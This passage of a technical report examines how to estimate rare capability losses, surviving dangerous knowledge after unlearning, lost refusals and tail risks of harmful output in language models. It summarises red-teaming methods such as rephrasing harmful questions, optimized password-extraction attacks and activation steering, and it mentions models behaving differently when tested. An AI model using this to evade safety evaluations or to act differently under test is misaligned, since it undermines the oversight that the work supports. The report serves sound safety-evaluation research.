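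Other training methods can preserve more of the rare successes. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions, using the same original model and mathematics problems for both. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%).

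After 8,192 independent failures, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is still about 3/8,192, or one in 2,700. In these studies, a lost problem is therefore one the tuned model solves too rarely for the test to detect. Yue and colleagues also discarded the least probable tokens when sampling, which may have removed some of the missing solutions.

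## Dangerous capabilities and beneficial ones

So far, this report has counted lost items as damage, but developers also fine-tune models to remove items on purpose. *Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and *unlearning* removes chosen knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. The evaluator worries that beneficial items were lost unseen but that dangerous ones survived unseen, so for dangerous items, the evaluator runs the estimators on the retained items instead of the lost ones.

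### Unseen losses and unseen survivors

Suppose the 2,000 items in the invented sample are pieces of dangerous knowledge, and after unlearning the tuned model still passes a test on 150 of them. If those 150 have the same frequency counts as the lost items in the earlier example, the results are the same. Items that survived unlearning but never appeared in the sample made up about 0.9% of the original model's draws, with a guaranteed upper limit of 1.6%, and there are at least about 169 of them.

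A minimum of 169 means that unlearning left more dangerous capabilities, or that fine-tuning removed more beneficial ones, than the test results show. A minimum near zero doesn't rule out either problem, because any number of rarer capabilities could have survived unlearning or been lost in fine-tuning. The upper limit gives some reassurance, but only about how often the unseen capabilities come up.

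If a test wrongly marks some surviving capabilities as lost, the upper limit on losses still holds. But when the capabilities are dangerous, the same errors mean that some survivors go uncounted. If the test missed half of the surviving singletons, the true unseen surviving mass would be about 1.8%, above the supposedly guaranteed maximum of 1.6%.

The success rate at which a capability counts as retained should depend on whether the capability is useful or dangerous. A student who asks about a theorem needs the right answer the first time, but someone looking for dangerous instructions can try a hundred times and keep the answer that works, if they can recognize it. Suppose the tuned model gets an item right on 10% of attempts. It will almost certainly fail a test that requires six right answers out of ten, so a useful item is lost for practical purposes. But the model will almost certainly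 succeed at least once in 100 attempts, so a dangerous item should still count as retained.

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. When Krishnan and colleagues trained models of several sizes to stop answering questions about invented people, the larger models answered fewer of them afterwards but could still complete more of the original biographies. If question answering had been the only test, unlearning would have looked most successful in the models that retained the most biographical text.

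Krishnan and colleagues found that unlearning removes rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. This helps when checking whether dangerous items were removed, because the survivors tend to be common and a sample is likely to include them. But the researchers were trying to remove every fact they tested. In practice, a rare dangerous item may survive because nobody put it on the list for removal. If the developers took that list from the evaluator's sample, the evaluator would need a new sample, as with regression tests.

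### Refusals that fine-tuning removes

Refusing harmful requests is useful, so each kind of harmful request that the original model refuses can count as a beneficial item. The refusal is lost if the tuned model complies. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 harmful requests from a fixed distribution and sorts them by kind. The original model refused them all, but the tuned model complies with 12 kinds that appeared once and three that appeared twice. The kinds of lost refusal that the sample missed make up about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, of harmful requests, and there are at least 12²/(2 × 3) = 24 such kinds.

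However, few refusals are completely reliable. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models without trying to get around their safety training. They first took one answer to each question under deterministic decoding, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

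| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures for 10,000 answers per question are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 on average would flag about 63% of the questions at least once. The much lower figure for OLMo 3 suggests that the judge made fewer false alarms than that, at least on OLMo 3's answers.

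The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If fine-tuning raised that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, an evaluator who asked the question only once before and once after would almost certainly see two refusals and miss the change.

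### What a clean test shows

Many safety tests find no failures, so they provide no frequency counts to work with. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand treated it formally in a medical journal in 1983.

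After 100,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 100,000, which still allows 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering it to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials. The limit covers all kinds of failure combined and does not show how many kinds there are. The rule also works for unlearning. If the tuned model fails the test on all 10,000 items freshly drawn from the original model, the items it would still pass make up at most about 0.03% of such draws.

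In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, should change anyone's opinion. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, a model with a harm rate of 0.001 has a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model with a rate of 0.0005 has a 77% chance. A regulator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance after a clean result.

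With 100,000 trials, the limit that Kaur derives is about 1.4 in 100,000. For any harm rate below that limit, a test with no failures changes the odds between that rate and half of it by less than a factor of two. The rule of three gives 3 in 100,000 for the same test because it identifies the rates that would very probably have produced at least one failure.

Small tests are enough for common harms. If 458 prompts produce no harmful result, the odds of a 1% harm rate relative to a 0.5% rate fall tenfold. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 relative to 1 in 20,000, the same reduction takes 46,049 prompts without a harmful result. A regulator who starts from even odds between those two lower rates, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would need 92,097 such prompts before approving release.

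These figures all assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a group, they would give only about as much information as 150 independent prompts. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 2%, compared with 0.6% if all 520 were independent.

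A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.001. But if the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. These success rates are illustrative. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers send hundreds of prompts.

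To measure the 90%, an evaluator needs a model that certainly has the dangerous capability, such as the original model, which the developer still has after unlearning. If attackers can't extract an item from the original model, their failure to extract it from the tuned model is no evidence that unlearning worked. Their success with the original may still overstate their chances with the tuned model, which may store the item in a way that makes it harder to extract.

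A clean result also applies only to the distribution the test prompts came from. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries were mostly ordinary requests, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send. But without evidence connecting test prompts to actual use, a clean test sets no limit on failures in use. If a model behaves differently when tested, the test is also not a fair sample of its behavior.

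### Why frequency is a poor measure of harm or value

A failure rate counts a mildly rude answer and working instructions for a weapon as one failure each. To account for severity, suppose item i has probability p_i and does harm h_i each time it comes up. The expected harm per draw from unseen items is the sum of p_i × h_i over those items. If no item's harm exceeds H, this sum is at most H times the missing mass. For example, if the unseen surviving mass is at most 1.6%, the expected harm is at most 0.016 × H per draw.

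If the harm one item can do has no maximum, a limit on how often unseen items come up does not limit the expected harm. An unseen item that comes up once in a billion draws and does a trillion units of harm adds 1,000 units to the expected harm per draw, but only one billionth to the missing mass.

The Good–Turing argument extends to harm. The evaluator adds up the harm each singleton does, rather than counting the singletons, and divides by n. This works on average because each item's expected contribution to the estimate is h_i × p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), almost the same as its expected contribution to the unseen harm. But a single item can dominate the result. If the 90 surviving singletons in the invented data each do one unit of harm, the estimate is 0.009 units per draw. If one of them does 10,000 units instead, the estimate rises to about 1.009, but it would have been about 0.009 if that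 item had not appeared.

The value of beneficial items varies just as much. Doctors may need to know about a particular drug interaction in only one of every ten million requests, but that answer may matter more than thousands of others. If people can name the most important items in advance, testing them directly is better than estimating how many are missing.

People who seek out a rare capability encounter it far more often than ordinary users do. If one request in a billion concerns a certain poison, a random sample of 100,000 requests will almost certainly include none about it, but someone who wants the poison may ask about it every time. That person's chance of success depends on how the model answers, and hardly at all on how often other people ask.

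An attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is meaningful only in relation to the attacks it covers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that it estimates a quantity defined by a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, how common each of the attackers' goals is, and what conditions the attackers work under. Success rates based on different goals, or on different numbers of attempts per goal, are not comparable.

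Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found a similar dependence when they estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated random prompts using a separate language model, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used. They therefore offer their results for comparing models, not for predicting how often such answers occur in use.

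The method reaches rare failures in stages. It finds a level of severity that a known share of prompts reaches, varies those prompts to find worse cases, and measures the share that reaches the next level. Multiplying the shares gives the probability of the more severe failure. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level and one in ten of those reaches the second, the probability of reaching the second is 1%. The method could estimate the probability of severe cases from as few as 200 evaluations.

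### Forecasting from near failures

Even a test without failures contains information about which queries came closest to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast the worst cases in a much larger set of queries. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the harmful behavior. They mainly forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which is the risk from the single worst query. Unlike an unseen-species estimate, this forecast doesn't address how many different failures exist.

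The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to estimate the score that one query in n exceeds.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is about 10^(−6) among 100 queries and 10^(−4) among 1,000. The exponent then shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^(−2.7), or about 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.8), or about 1.7%, for 100,000.

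Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Of the straight-line forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Their average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

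They also used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among as many as 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful output, because many small probabilities add up.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

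Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the unaltered model divided by its probability under the altered one. This requires access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues then split 7,725 rephrased questions at random, and the risks in 30% of them predicted the highest risks in the other 70% well. This was an easy test because the larger part was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and both contained rewordings of the same 309 questions.

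### How well the forecasts hold up

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that the straight line continues beyond the evaluation data and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that will carry the highest risks. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation queries and the later ones from the same distribution and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

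Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real chatbot users' prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The typical forecast from 44 prompts was too low for all eleven models at some of the larger prompt-set sizes tested. At the worst size for each model, the highest actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

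The forecasts can also be too high. When Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar measure of offensive first words on a broader set of prompts, the average forecast for one small model was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 and with 25,000. Forecasts of the longest and most toxic replies were also too high on average. The researchers suggest that these scores level off near a maximum while the fitted line keeps rising. Since the direction of the error varies, a developer can't make the forecast safe by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

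A rare kind of prompt can make the forecast much too low. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, but a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the 44 contain none, a line fitted to them describes only the weaker attacks.

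This is another unseen-species problem, with kinds of prompt as the species. An evaluator could sort the evaluation prompts by kind and use f1/n to estimate what fraction of later prompts will be of a kind not in the evaluation. If that fraction is 1%, a billion uses will include about 10 million prompts for which the forecast has no data.

Comparing the overall distribution of evaluation prompts with that of real ones may not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by two standard measures, yet their highest scores can differ by any amount if the number of uses is large enough.

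Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts also improved the forecasts, but the models they checked replied to ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Eighty prompts are too few to show whether the extra fine-tuning removed any rare abilities.
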